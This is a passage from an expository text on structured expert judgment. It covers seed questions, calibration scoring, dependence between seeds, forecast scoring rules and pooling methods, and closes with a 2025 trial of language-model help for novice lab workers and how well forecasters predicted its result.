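Most studies use one of the two "reasonable" kinds. In an example from Hanea and Nane, the target question was how a parasite, *Bonamia ostreae*, would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. No data existed on that combination, so the analysts asked seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. Each seed differed from the target in one respect, and experts still had to reason about both the parasite and the host.

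Nobody can look up the answers to predictive seeds, so experts who work remotely can answer them unsupervised. If the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane advise the facilitator to sit with each expert, at least by video, while she answers. But a predictive seed can be about the past if its answer hasn't been published yet. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, experts estimate in November 2019 what share of European children went unvaccinated between 2015 and 2018, which an official report will reveal in December. The target is the same share in 2030. The seeds test whether the experts know the recent past, but they can't test how well the experts allow for future events, which is most of what makes the target difficult.

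Seeds should also require the same kind of reasoning as the target. In a study of space debris, seven experts answered seed questions about how many pieces of tracked debris entered orbit in various years between 1961 and 1986. The target questions were about the amount of debris over the next ten years. Cooke and Goossens regard these seeds as a failure. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random.

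Hanea and Nane add that seed questions and target questions should have the same format. They cite two studies in which experts gave quantiles for single quantities and judged how strongly those quantities depended on each other. Experts who did better at one task tended to do worse at the other. An analyst therefore can't assume someone who gives good ranges for protein yields will also give good probabilities that a protocol works.

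A good calibration score shows that experts' uncertainty is about right, but not that they can predict better than a simple rule, even when the seed questions perfectly resemble the target questions. In a study of options trading, nine experts predicted the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange at each day's close, so the seeds were the target questions themselves. Their pooled answers had a calibration score of 0.95, but the experts predicted the price no better than a simple historical average did.

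### Seeds for accidents nobody can stage

The joint American and European studies of reactor accidents in the 1990s show how seeds work when nobody can run the experiment of interest. Two computer programs completed in 1990, MACCS in the U.S. and COSYMA in Europe, estimate the harm from a release of radioactive material. Harper's *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* dates the joint analysis of their uncertainties to 1991. The programs need values for quantities such as deposition velocity, which measures how quickly airborne material settles on a surface. Cooke and Goossens (1999) explain in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* that the programs use one deposition velocity for each contaminant on pasture, although the true value can vary tenfold between species of grass.

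No one will release a reactor's contents over farmland to measure how quickly they deposit. But researchers had measured deposition velocities in other experiments, and the analysts used 14 of these measurements as test questions, or seeds. The measurements didn't match the wind speeds, particle sizes and surfaces in the target questions, so the experts had to extrapolate from one set of conditions to another.

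The analysts also had to ask about measurable quantities, because the institutes that had built the models of how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and animals couldn't supply any experts who could put ranges on the models' internal coefficients. Experts could put ranges on quantities that the models predict, and the analysts worked backwards from those to the coefficients.

*Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty* describes eight panels of American and European experts. Cooke and Goossens's database gives results for seven sets of questions, with dry deposition and deposition by rain listed separately. The last two columns show the pools' calibration scores.

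| Subject | Experts | All questions | Seed questions | Equal weighting | Performance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 77 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 87 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Deposition by rain | 7 | 50 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Transport in animals | 7 | 80 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Dose inside the body | 8 | 332 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 489 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
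| Transport in soil | 4 | 244 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The joint studies gave every expert equal weight because the organizers wanted each group with a stake in the result to have an equal voice. The equal-weight pools scored below 0.05 on three of the seven subjects, and the performance-weighted pools did so on only one. This comparison is biased toward performance weighting, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the pools.

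The results on soil were poor under any weighting. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the seed questions and the answers, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the failure to a small panel and bad luck. Even where the scores were good, they were based on a small share of the questions. For early health effects, 15 seed questions were used to judge the reliability of more than 470 other answers.

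### How many seeds are enough?

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, however many target questions there are. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, provided the elicitation lasts at least a day and has no more than 35 target questions. They say they base this on experience, since nobody has properly studied how quickly experts tire. Cooke and Goossens found that fatigue sets in after two hours.

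With few seed questions, the calibration score often fails to detect overconfidence. The table shows how often an expert would score below 0.05 if her medians were unbiased but her 90% ranges were too narrow. The figures for 30 seeds come from Calleo's simulations, and those for ten come from a direct calculation on the same assumptions.

| True values inside her 90% ranges, in the long run | Chance of scoring below 0.05 with ten seeds | With 30 seeds |
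|---|---|---|
| 90% (well calibrated) | 3% | 4% |
| 81% | 11% | 23% |
| 71% | 27% | 65% |
| 59% | 56% | 96% |

A ten-seed test therefore fails to flag nearly three quarters of the experts whose ranges miss the true value 29% of the time. A low score is much stronger evidence than a high one, because only 3% of well-calibrated experts would get a low score by chance. Calleo credits Eggstaff and colleagues, among others, with showing that the score separates experts better as the number of seeds grows.

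Because the score gets stricter with more seeds, an expert who skips some has an unfair advantage. *Excalibur* and similar programs correct for this with a setting called calibration power, which multiplies the number of seeds in the score's formula by a chosen fraction. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives an example from the Lake Erie panel. Ten of its 11 experts answered all 15 seeds, and one answered only 11. The analysts scored everyone as if there had been 11 seeds, which raised the best-calibrated expert's score from 0.66 to 0.76.

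Analysts can abuse the setting, because a lower number of seeds makes every score look better. In the space debris study, the analysts chose the number that gave the pool its best result. Cooke and Goossens say they have since dropped this practice. Hanea and Nane advise using the setting only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds.

Analysts have counted seed questions as fewer than their actual number when several of them tested the same judgment. In a study of Dutch flood defences, experts estimated the ratio of predicted to measured water levels at several stations, and each station supplied several measurements of the same ratio. This gave 47 seeds, but the experts had made far fewer separate judgments, so the analysts counted the seeds as ten, a number they chose without a formula.

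### When one cause moves many answers

Calleo's paper gives such a formula. The calibration score treats each seed as a separate piece of evidence, which is right only if the seeds are independent. Suppose the seeds are the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. If violence rises around the world, most of the true values may land above an expert's medians, and several above her 95% quantiles. Even if her range for each region was right given what anyone knew beforehand, she could get a terrible score because of that one surprise.

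In Calleo's simulations, every expert was well calibrated on each individual question. Calleo scattered the seeds over a square and made experts' errors on nearby seeds tend to go in the same direction. In the strongest setting, the correlation was up to 0.8 for neighbouring seeds and fell to about 0.3 for seeds 30% of the square's width apart. The table gives the share of these experts who scored below 0.05, which should be about 5%.

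| Seeds | Independent seeds | Weak dependence | Strongest dependence | Equivalent number of independent seeds (strongest dependence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 6% | 14% | 6 |
| 20 | 4% | 8% | 25% | 9 |
| 30 | 5% | 13% | 39% | 10 |
| 100 | 6% | 29% | 68% | 13 |

The 68% comes from a case with far more seeds than real panels use. With the usual 10 to 20 seeds, between 14% and 25% of well-calibrated experts failed under the strongest dependence. The problem grows with the number of seeds because the formula counts each new seed in full, even though most of the information it provides is already in the others.

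The last column is the effective number of seeds. Calleo calculates it by dividing the actual number by the design effect, which measures how much more the bin counts vary from one set of true values to another than they would if the seeds were independent. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, the design effect for N seeds and the usual three quantiles is at least

1 + 0.271 × (N − 1) × ρ

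With a correlation of 0.25, this is about 1.6 for ten seeds, so they are worth at most six independent ones. Twenty seeds are worth at most nine, and a hundred at most 13. As N grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/(0.271 × 0.25), or about 15, because averaging over more seeds removes the errors specific to each seed but not the error they share.

The analyst can correct an expert's score by setting the calibration power to one divided by the design effect. Expert B from the earlier example scored 0.002, with six of ten true values outside his ranges. He would score about 0.02 if the design effect were 1.5, and about 0.06 if it were 2. With a design effect of 2 and no cut-off, his weight against expert A would rise from 0.3% to about 8%.

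Calleo then estimated the effective number of seeds in three real studies by checking whether the true values of seeds that shared a region, a period or a type of quantity fell in similar parts of the experts' distributions. The 21 seeds in a study of political violence were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the 18 in a study of terrorism and conflict to about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil and economic growth to about 11. The dependence between seeds was statistically significant in all three studies.

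These estimates are rough. If most true values fall above an expert's medians, she may tend to guess low, or something unexpected may have raised many of the true values together, and one set of true values isn't enough to tell which. Calleo had to limit how far the dependence could extend, and the estimates reached that limit in all three studies. Other reasonable choices gave 8 to 15 effective seeds for political violence. The verdicts on some experts changed too. One member of the terrorism panel scored 0.015 before correction and between 0.017 and 0.145 after it, depending on the choice.

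### The three quarters who fail

Calleo also recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies. Without correction, 75% scored below 0.05. The share fell to 61% with an assumed design effect of 1.5 and to 53% with one of 2. Calleo could estimate the dependence in only three studies, so the corrected figures assume that every study had the same amount.

Dependence between seed questions could explain some of the calibration failures but not most of them, so the claim that most experts are poorly calibrated holds up fairly well. Half of the 45 studies had ten seeds or fewer, and in the simulations only 14% of well-calibrated experts failed with ten seeds, even under the strongest dependence. A design effect of 2 would therefore be extreme for a typical study.

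Passing the test after correction for dependence doesn't show that an expert is well calibrated either. The correction has the same effect as using fewer seed questions, which makes the test less able to detect poor calibration. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent seed questions, the test detected 65% of experts whose ranges were 35% narrower than they should have been. With moderately dependent questions and a correctly adjusted score, it detected only 34% of them.

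Some of the low scores in the nuclear studies may also reflect one error repeated across many seeds. All but one of the 14 true deposition velocities were above the equal-weight pool's median. If something common to the measurements made them higher than the experts expected, the 13 high values are closer to one miss than to 13 separate misses. Counting the 14 seeds as seven would raise the pool's score from 0.001 to about 0.05. Shared error is a weaker explanation for the soil panel's low score, because counting its 31 seeds as about 15 would raise that score only from 0.0001 to about 0.014.

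Weights change less than scores, because the classical model gives most of the weight to one or two experts, who usually still have the most after a correction. Correcting for a design effect of 2 changed which expert had the most weight in 9% of the 45 studies. But correcting for a design effect of even 1.25 shifted more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of them.

### Seeds from one laboratory

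An analyst testing experts on laboratory work might take all the seed questions from one laboratory's records. These would be easy to find and similar to a target experiment in the same building, but the experiments behind them would share an incubator, a supplier and perhaps a technician. If one batch of cells was weak, every yield that month would be low, and experts who had judged each experiment sensibly would all look overconfident.

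More results from the same laboratory would help little once the shared causes dominate. The analyst would learn more about the experts with ten seed questions from each of three laboratories than with thirty from one, as long as the laboratories' problems were unrelated. However, results from other laboratories resemble the target less. A laboratory that only runs its own experiments may reasonably prefer its own records, since knowing about its unreliable incubator helps an expert predict results there. It should then draw the seed questions from different months, staff and materials, and treat the scores as if they came from fewer questions.

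### Testing whether the scores carry over

Calleo's result gives another reason not to treat the out-of-sample tests, in which performance weighting won 42 of 49 panels, as conclusive. Those tests split each panel's seeds without regard to subject, so related seeds often ended up both in the set used to calculate the weights and in the set used to test them. An expert who happened to expect a worldwide rise in violence would do well on both sets for the same reason. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together. In the political violence study, for example, an analyst could hold back all eight regional counts of attacks in 2016 and calculate the weights from the other seeds.

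Researchers could rerun the public data in this way, but they would need to know what each seed question was about, and Hanea and Nane note that some older studies never published their questions. Past values of the same quantities would also help. For example, twenty years of regional figures would show how often the regions rise and fall together, so researchers wouldn't have to estimate this from the experts' answers.

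Correcting the scores for dependence may not improve the pools. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds, then tested the pools on 40 new questions affected by a different set of surprises. Performance weighting without a cut-off reduced the pool's error by 14% to 19% compared with equal weighting, and the corrected scores did no better than the ordinary ones. With the optimized cut-off, which analysts normally use, the results ranged from 6% better than equal weighting to 1% worse. The simulation assumed that ability carries over, since each expert kept the same skill on the new questions. Even so, concentrating the weight on one or two experts lost most of the benefit.

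The test described earlier, which fixes the weights before anyone knows the target answers, could show whether real experts' ability carries over from seed questions to targets. To learn how close the seeds must be, researchers could give the same experts two sets, one close to the targets and one from a neighbouring subject, and set weights from each. If only the weights from the close seeds beat equal weighting on the targets, that would show that neighbouring subjects are a poor substitute. If neither set of weights did, over enough panels to rule out bad luck, finding seeds would be hard to justify except as a check on the pool's calibration.

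## Turning judgments into the probability that something works

Someone deciding whether to run an experiment usually wants the probability that it will work. An analyst can ask experts for that probability directly, or ask for quantiles of a measured result, as in the classical model, and use them to calculate the probability that the result passes a threshold. Asking directly is simpler, but makes it much harder to learn which experts to trust.

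### Scoring yes/no forecasts

The most direct way to check an expert's calibration is to group the forecasts by stated probability and count how many events in each group happened. Suppose a reviewer gives ten protocols an 80% chance each and six work. If each protocol really had an 80% chance, the probability of six or fewer working would be about 0.12, so her record is compatible with good calibration. It is also compatible with overconfidence, because exactly six successes would be nearly three times as likely if each protocol had a 60% chance.

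It can take many forecasts to tell whether a reviewer is well calibrated. Suppose the analyst uses a test that wrongly flags 5% of well-calibrated reviewers. To have an 80% chance of catching a reviewer whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, the analyst needs about 30 such forecasts. If they come true 70% of the time, the analyst needs about 110.

Few reviewers give the same probability often enough to check it on its own, so analysts group nearby forecasts. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, a 2022 paper, warns that measured calibration can vary significantly with the choice of groups. For example, a reviewer might give ten protocols a 72% chance of working, of which nine work, and ten others a 78% chance, of which six work. If all 20 are in one group, 15 worked, which matches her average forecast of 75%. If the two sets are grouped separately, she looks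 too cautious about the first ten and too confident about the others.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score can both be calculated for a single forecast, without grouping forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

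| Forecast | Brier score if it works | Brier score if it fails | Logarithmic score if it works | Logarithmic score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Both scores are strictly proper, but if an experiment fails, the Brier penalty is barely larger after a 99.9% forecast of success than after a 99% forecast, while the penalty on the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit, is 50% larger. The logarithmic score therefore suits decisions in which a confident mistake would be disastrous. Some researchers add up the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every Brier score.

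An average Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which is lower when the expert's groups separate events that happen from events that don't. The reviewer who said 80% and saw six successes out of ten averages 0.28, of which (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04, is calibration and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, is refinement. Lower scores are better, so she would have done better by answering 50% every time, which averages 0.25. With one more success, her own forecasts would have averaged 0.22, which is better than 0.25.

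Luck can therefore hide an expert's knowledge. Suppose every protocol has either an 80% or a 20% chance of working, and one expert always knows which chance applies. In about 12% of ten-protocol tests, she will still score worse than someone who always answers 50%.

Brier scores also depend on how often the events happen. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared forecasts on several sets of questions. In one set, drawn from the IARPA tournament, 19% of the events happened. In another, made up of attempts to replicate social science findings, 52% succeeded. Someone who forecast the set's overall rate for every question would average 0.15 on the first set and 0.25 on the second, without any skill at telling which events would happen. Experts' scores are therefore comparable only if the experts answered the same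 questions.

A laboratory that only wants to know which protocols to try first can judge forecasts by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An expert who gives 60% to every protocol that works and 50% to every one that fails gets a perfect score of 1, although her probabilities are badly calibrated.

### How many events Cooke's score needs

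Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, set out Cooke's calibration score for events. The expert sorts events into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. The analyst takes the midpoint of each bin as its stated probability, pᵢ, and finds the share of its events that happened, sᵢ. The discrepancy in one bin is

I(sᵢ; pᵢ) = sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))

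The analyst multiplies this by twice the number of events in the bin, adds the results for the ten bins, and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. As with quantiles, the score is the p-value.

Measuring calibration takes more seed questions about events than about quantities. Every quantile question uses the same four probabilities, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so the results of ten questions can be pooled into one comparison. Ten events may fall into ten different probability bins, with one result in each.

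Cooke and a colleague proposed, as a rule of thumb, that each bin should have enough events for the analyst to expect at least four to happen and at least four not to. The 0–10% bin, with its midpoint of 5%, then needs 80 events, while the bins on either side of 50% need nine each. All ten bins together need 288 events if the expert fills each with exactly the minimum. If she used the bins equally often, she would have to judge 800. The 49 recent studies of quantities used between 7 and 21 seeds. Even in the four-year IARPA tournament, no participant who used IDEA answered more than 96 questions.

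With too few events, the score can be very lenient. Suppose an expert puts ten events in the 70–80% bin and only three of them happen. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 200 attempts, but the total is 8.9 and the score is 0.54. The score is this high because the nine empty bins add nothing to the total, while the chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom allows for a contribution from each bin. Hanea and Nane found the same leniency when they simulated perfectly calibrated experts with ten events each. Scores above 0.8 were more common than scores below 0.3, although they should have been less common.

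They proposed another score, whose distribution they can calculate exactly for any number of events. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total that the expert's probabilities imply, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If an expert gives ten events a 95% chance and ten others a 5% chance, and five of each happen, the total is ten, as she predicted, so she gets a perfect score even though her forecasts were no better than tossing a coin. In the tournament data, this score and a version of Cooke's sometimes differed by more than 0.7 for the same person, even when that person had answered more than 20 questions.

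There is little evidence that performance weighting improves yes/no forecasts. Hanea and colleagues had enough tournament data to try it in only one year, on a group of the previous year's best forecasters. The performance-weighted forecasts had slightly better Brier scores than the equally weighted ones, but the difference was not significant, and the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. The out-of-sample tests that favoured performance weighting all concerned measured quantities. Adding quantity questions to get enough data for weighting isn't a good option either, because Hanea and Nane advise against mixing them with yes/no questions in one study.

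### Reading the probability off a measured result

The alternative is to ask about a result on a continuous scale. Suppose a laboratory will count an experiment as a success if it yields at least 30% as much protein as a reference method. Expert A gives quantiles of 2, 20 and 70, and expert B gives 10, 40 and 60, the same as they gave for cell survival.

The threshold of 30 falls between A's median of 20 and her 95th percentile of 70. She puts 45% of her probability in that range, and the classical model spreads it evenly, so four fifths of it lies above 30. She puts another 5% above 70. For B, the threshold falls between 10 and 40. He also puts 45% in that range, a third of which lies above 30, and he puts another 50% above 40.

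A: 0.45 × (70 − 30)/(70 − 20) + 0.05 = 0.41

B: 0.45 × (40 − 30)/(40 − 10) + 0.50 = 0.65

As with cell survival, an equally weighted pool gives success a 53% chance, and the performance-weighted pool, in which A has most of the weight, gives it 41%. A laboratory that runs only experiments that are more likely than not to succeed would run this one under equal weighting but not under performance weighting.

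Asking for quantiles gets more information from each seed than asking a yes/no question. If one experiment yields 28% of the reference and another yields 1%, a yes/no question records both as failures. But the 28% falls in the bin above A's median and the 1% falls below her 5% quantile, so the two results give different evidence about her judgment.

However, the probability depends partly on how the analyst fills in the distribution between the quantiles. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is common for yields, A's probability of success drops from 0.41 to 0.35, and B's from 0.65 to 0.59. The elicitor can reduce this dependence by asking for more quantiles near the threshold. If A added that her 75% quantile was 35, her probability of success would be 0.33. The elicitor can also ask her directly for the probability of reaching 30%, show her both figures,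 and let her resolve any difference.

How the analyst fills in the rest of the distribution matters even more when the threshold is in a tail. If success required 80% of the reference yield, A's chance would be 3.3% with the analyst's scale ending at 100% and 4.6% with it ending at 200%. Yields above 100% are possible because a new method can beat the reference. The seed questions tested only her stated quantiles, so her calibration score doesn't help to choose between these figures.

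### Assurance in drug development

A's distribution also has to describe the result of the run the laboratory will do. She might instead have been thinking of what the method yields on average, and a single run can land well above or below that. Drug developers have the same problem, because nobody knows a drug's true effect and a trial measures it with error.

They used to plan trials mainly around power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if the drug has an effect of a particular size. Assurance, which Ren and Oakley (2013), in *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, describe as an alternative to a power calculation, averages over the effects that experts think possible:

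assurance = sum over possible effects of (probability of the effect × probability that the trial succeeds given that effect)

Suppose a trial has 90% power if a drug works as hoped, and a 2.5% chance of a favourable result if it does nothing. If experts give the drug a 60% chance of working as hoped and a 40% chance of doing nothing, the assurance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025, or 55%. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* (Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues, 2022) reports that the drug company GSK adopted assurance partly because late-stage trials across the industry succeeded less often than their 90% power seemed to imply.

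Stylianou and colleagues used it to plan a trial in Kenya of sunflower seed oil, rubbed on the skin of very small premature babies to prevent infection and death. Nine panel members read the earlier studies and gave the oil a 66% chance of reducing deaths in babies of up to 1,500 grams. If it did, they thought the reduction would be between 1% and 50%. The researchers therefore assigned a 34% probability to no reduction and spread the other 66% evenly across that range. They then simulated a million trials, counting a trial as a success if it showed a significant reduction of at least 15% and as a failure if the reduction was below 10%.

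Of the simulated trials, 47% succeeded, 45% failed and 8% fell in between. Stylianou and colleagues concluded that the trial would probably give a clear answer. But the 47% comes almost entirely from the panel's figures and the researchers' choice of a flat distribution, since 0.66 × (50 − 15)/(50 − 1) is 0.47. If they had assumed that small reductions were more likely than large ones, with the probability falling linearly to zero at 50%, the same calculation would have given 34%.

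Five of the nine panel members had helped design the trial, which Stylianou and colleagues acknowledge as a possible conflict of interest. This seems hard to avoid when few people know the subject. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* describes a similar exercise whose two experts were the trial's co-leaders. Nobody can check the 47% against a result, because the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the Kenyan trial past the end of the partnership that was to run it.

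Low assurance can also be a reason not to run a trial. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two kinds of joint replacement for elbow fractures, experts agreed that typical pain scores a year later would be 14 and 17 out of 50. Given the spread they expected between patients, the calculation showed that a trial with pain as its main outcome was unlikely to find a benefit for either operation.

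The same averaging applies to repeated attempts. Suppose a reviewer thinks a protocol is equally likely to be a sound one that works 90% of the time or a flawed one that works 10% of the time. By her estimate, a single attempt has a 50% chance of working. The probability that at least one of three attempts works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1³) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³), or 64%. Treating the attempts as independent would give 1 − 0.5³, or 88%, which is too high because a flawed protocol stays flawed on every attempt.

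### When there is nothing to measure

Some experiments have no partial result. A crystal forms or it doesn't, and a contaminated culture gives no yield to compare with the threshold. Quantiles work badly here because the classical model assumes a continuous scale. Hanea and Nane's guide to the model gives the example of an expert asked how many of 10 healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If her median is 1, the only lower whole number for her 5% quantile is 0, which implies a 1 in 20 chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. If she gives quantiles of 3, 3 and 10, she has put 45% of her probability on exactly 3, which a continuous distribution can't represent.

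The panel on sunflower oil suggests a way round this. An expert first gives the probability that the experiment produces anything measurable, then gives quantiles for the amount if it does. If A gave a 60% chance of getting any protein and kept her earlier quantiles for the yield in that case, her chance of reaching the threshold would be 0.6 × 0.41, or about 25%. The analyst can score her quantiles on the seed experiments that produced something. The 60% is still a yes/no forecast, and it may be the more important judgment if most failed experiments produce nothing measurable.

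If a laboratory can repeat an experiment many times, the analyst can instead ask experts what share of 20 runs would work, which is nearly a continuous quantity. Each seed question would then also need results from many runs, which few laboratories have.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues took two sets of forecasts and treated the lowest, best and highest probabilities that IDEA collects for a one-off event as 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The pooled results were mediocre on every measure. The researchers suspect this was because nobody had told the participants that their bounds would be treated as 5% and 95% quantiles.

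### Should the analyst push pooled probabilities outwards?

Averaging probabilities gives a result too close to 50% when reviewers have separate evidence, as with the two reviewers whose combined probability should have been 94% rather than 80%. An analyst can correct for this by raising the odds of the average to a power. A power of 2 turns odds of 4:1 (80%) into 16:1 (94%). If both reviewers got their 80% from the same published paper, the right power is 1, which leaves the average unchanged.

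Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues tested a similar correction, which passes the average through an S-shaped curve. On the replication forecasts, the curve turned an average of 60% into 77%, 70% into 94% and 80% into 99%. They compared it with up to 20 other ways of combining forecasts on three sets of questions: 25 research findings, 155 events from the tournament, and 304 more events judged by another team's forecasters. On each set, the correction ranked best on at least three of four measures, while the plain average ranked among the worst on at least two. The replication forecasts are probably the closest match to judging a protocol, because participants had to say whether a repeated study would give the stated result.

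That result is weaker than it looks, because none of the differences was significant and the researchers chose the curve's steepness to get the best performance on outcomes they already knew. On the replication findings, the adjusted forecasts were among the worst calibrated. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues explain that moving the average further from 50% helps when it is usually on the right side of 50%, as it was for more than 84% of the questions. If a group's average is often on the wrong side, the same adjustment would increase its errors.

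Members of the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, write in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that their pooling algorithms became more extreme over the years and gave them a critical advantage. They had thousands of forecasters and hundreds of resolved questions from which to learn how extreme to make the pooled forecasts. Where no such record exists, an analyst can ask each person to predict what the others will say. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* describes a method that uses these predictions to weight the forecasts and then makes the average more extreme, and reports that it beat existing methods. Researchers have also used such predictions to estimate how much information a group shares, which determines how much more extreme the average should be.

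Pushing a forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose only 20% of a laboratory's new protocols work, and two well-calibrated reviewers with separate evidence each give a new protocol a 40% chance. Each reviewer's evidence has raised the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. Combined, their evidence raises the odds to about 1.8:1, or 64%, but the S-shaped curve would lower their average of 40% to 23%. Forecasts should instead be pushed away from the usual success rate. A laboratory might know this rate for its own protocols, but Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues say it is more often unknown.

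The argument for pushing the averaged probability toward 0% or 100% also assumes that each expert is well calibrated, which most experts in Cooke's panels were not. If a reviewer says 80% when 70% would be right, averaging may only cancel her overconfidence, as it seems to have done in the equally weighted pools for measured quantities.

Pushing the average too far toward certainty can also make forecasts worse. Moving a forecast from 80% to 99% improves the expected Brier score only if such protocols work more than about 90% of the time. If they work 80% of the time, the logarithmic score gets much worse, because one protocol in five fails after receiving a 99% forecast. An analyst without a record of past forecasts and outcomes should therefore keep the average unchanged unless there is good reason to think that the experts relied on different evidence.

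## Whom to ask: specialists, proven forecasters or language models

The panels in Cooke's databases consist of specialists in the subject. Some researchers prefer generalists who have done well in forecasting tournaments, and others have recently tried replacing the panel with language models.

Specialists are the most obvious people to ask because they may know of problems that would make a protocol fail, such as one reagent interfering with another. But about three quarters of the specialists in Cooke's later database had calibration scores below 0.05, and years of experience didn't predict who judged better in the reef study.

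A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually from geopolitical tournaments. That record can cover far more questions than the ten or so seed questions in a typical elicitation, so luck explains less of it. But it mostly concerns elections and treaties, and a good political forecaster may have no special ability to predict the result of a cell culture experiment.

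Language models are cheap and fast. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. A model can answer in minutes, work through hundreds of seed questions without fatigue, and answer a reworded question without being influenced by its earlier answer. However, it may give a confident figure with little basis, or the answer may have been in its training data.

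### The 2025 wet-lab trial

A trial in the summer of 2025 let researchers compare how well specialists and superforecasters predicted a laboratory result. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, wanted to know whether language models help beginners with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

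Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from checked it against a fixed standard. The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The table combines the main result with the figures for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

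| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the language-model group completed all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that the success rate on the core tasks was 1.32 times as high with language models as without them, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the success rate to a doubling.

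Even if an expert correctly estimates the success rate of each step, multiplying those rates can also underestimate the chance of completing them all. The internet group's rates on the three core tasks multiply to about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three, more than five times that rate. People who managed one task were much more likely to manage the others, partly because nobody could attempt the virus before growing cells.

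Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as suggesting the wrong DNA fragments and reagents. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so its result may already be out of date.

### What 77 forecasters expected

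Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what percentage of each trial group would complete the three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the medians below. Hong and colleagues give the assumptions that the trial's designers made when they chose the number of participants. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

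| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial designers | 19% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Some of these misses could be bad luck. If beginners with only the internet really had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer of 76 would succeed about 9% of the time. If they had a 30% chance, as the typical virologist thought, that would happen less than once in a million trials. The superforecasters' estimate of 8% for this group was close to the result, but like everyone else, they expected too much from the language models. If the group with models had really had the 16% chance they forecast, four or fewer of 77 would have succeeded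 only about 0.4% of the time.

The evidence that superforecasters are better than specialists is weak. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with all the specialists together, and virologists with everyone else, and found no significant differences. The closest to significance was the virologists' higher forecast for the group with language models (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled their forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that a new set of forecasters would change that order.

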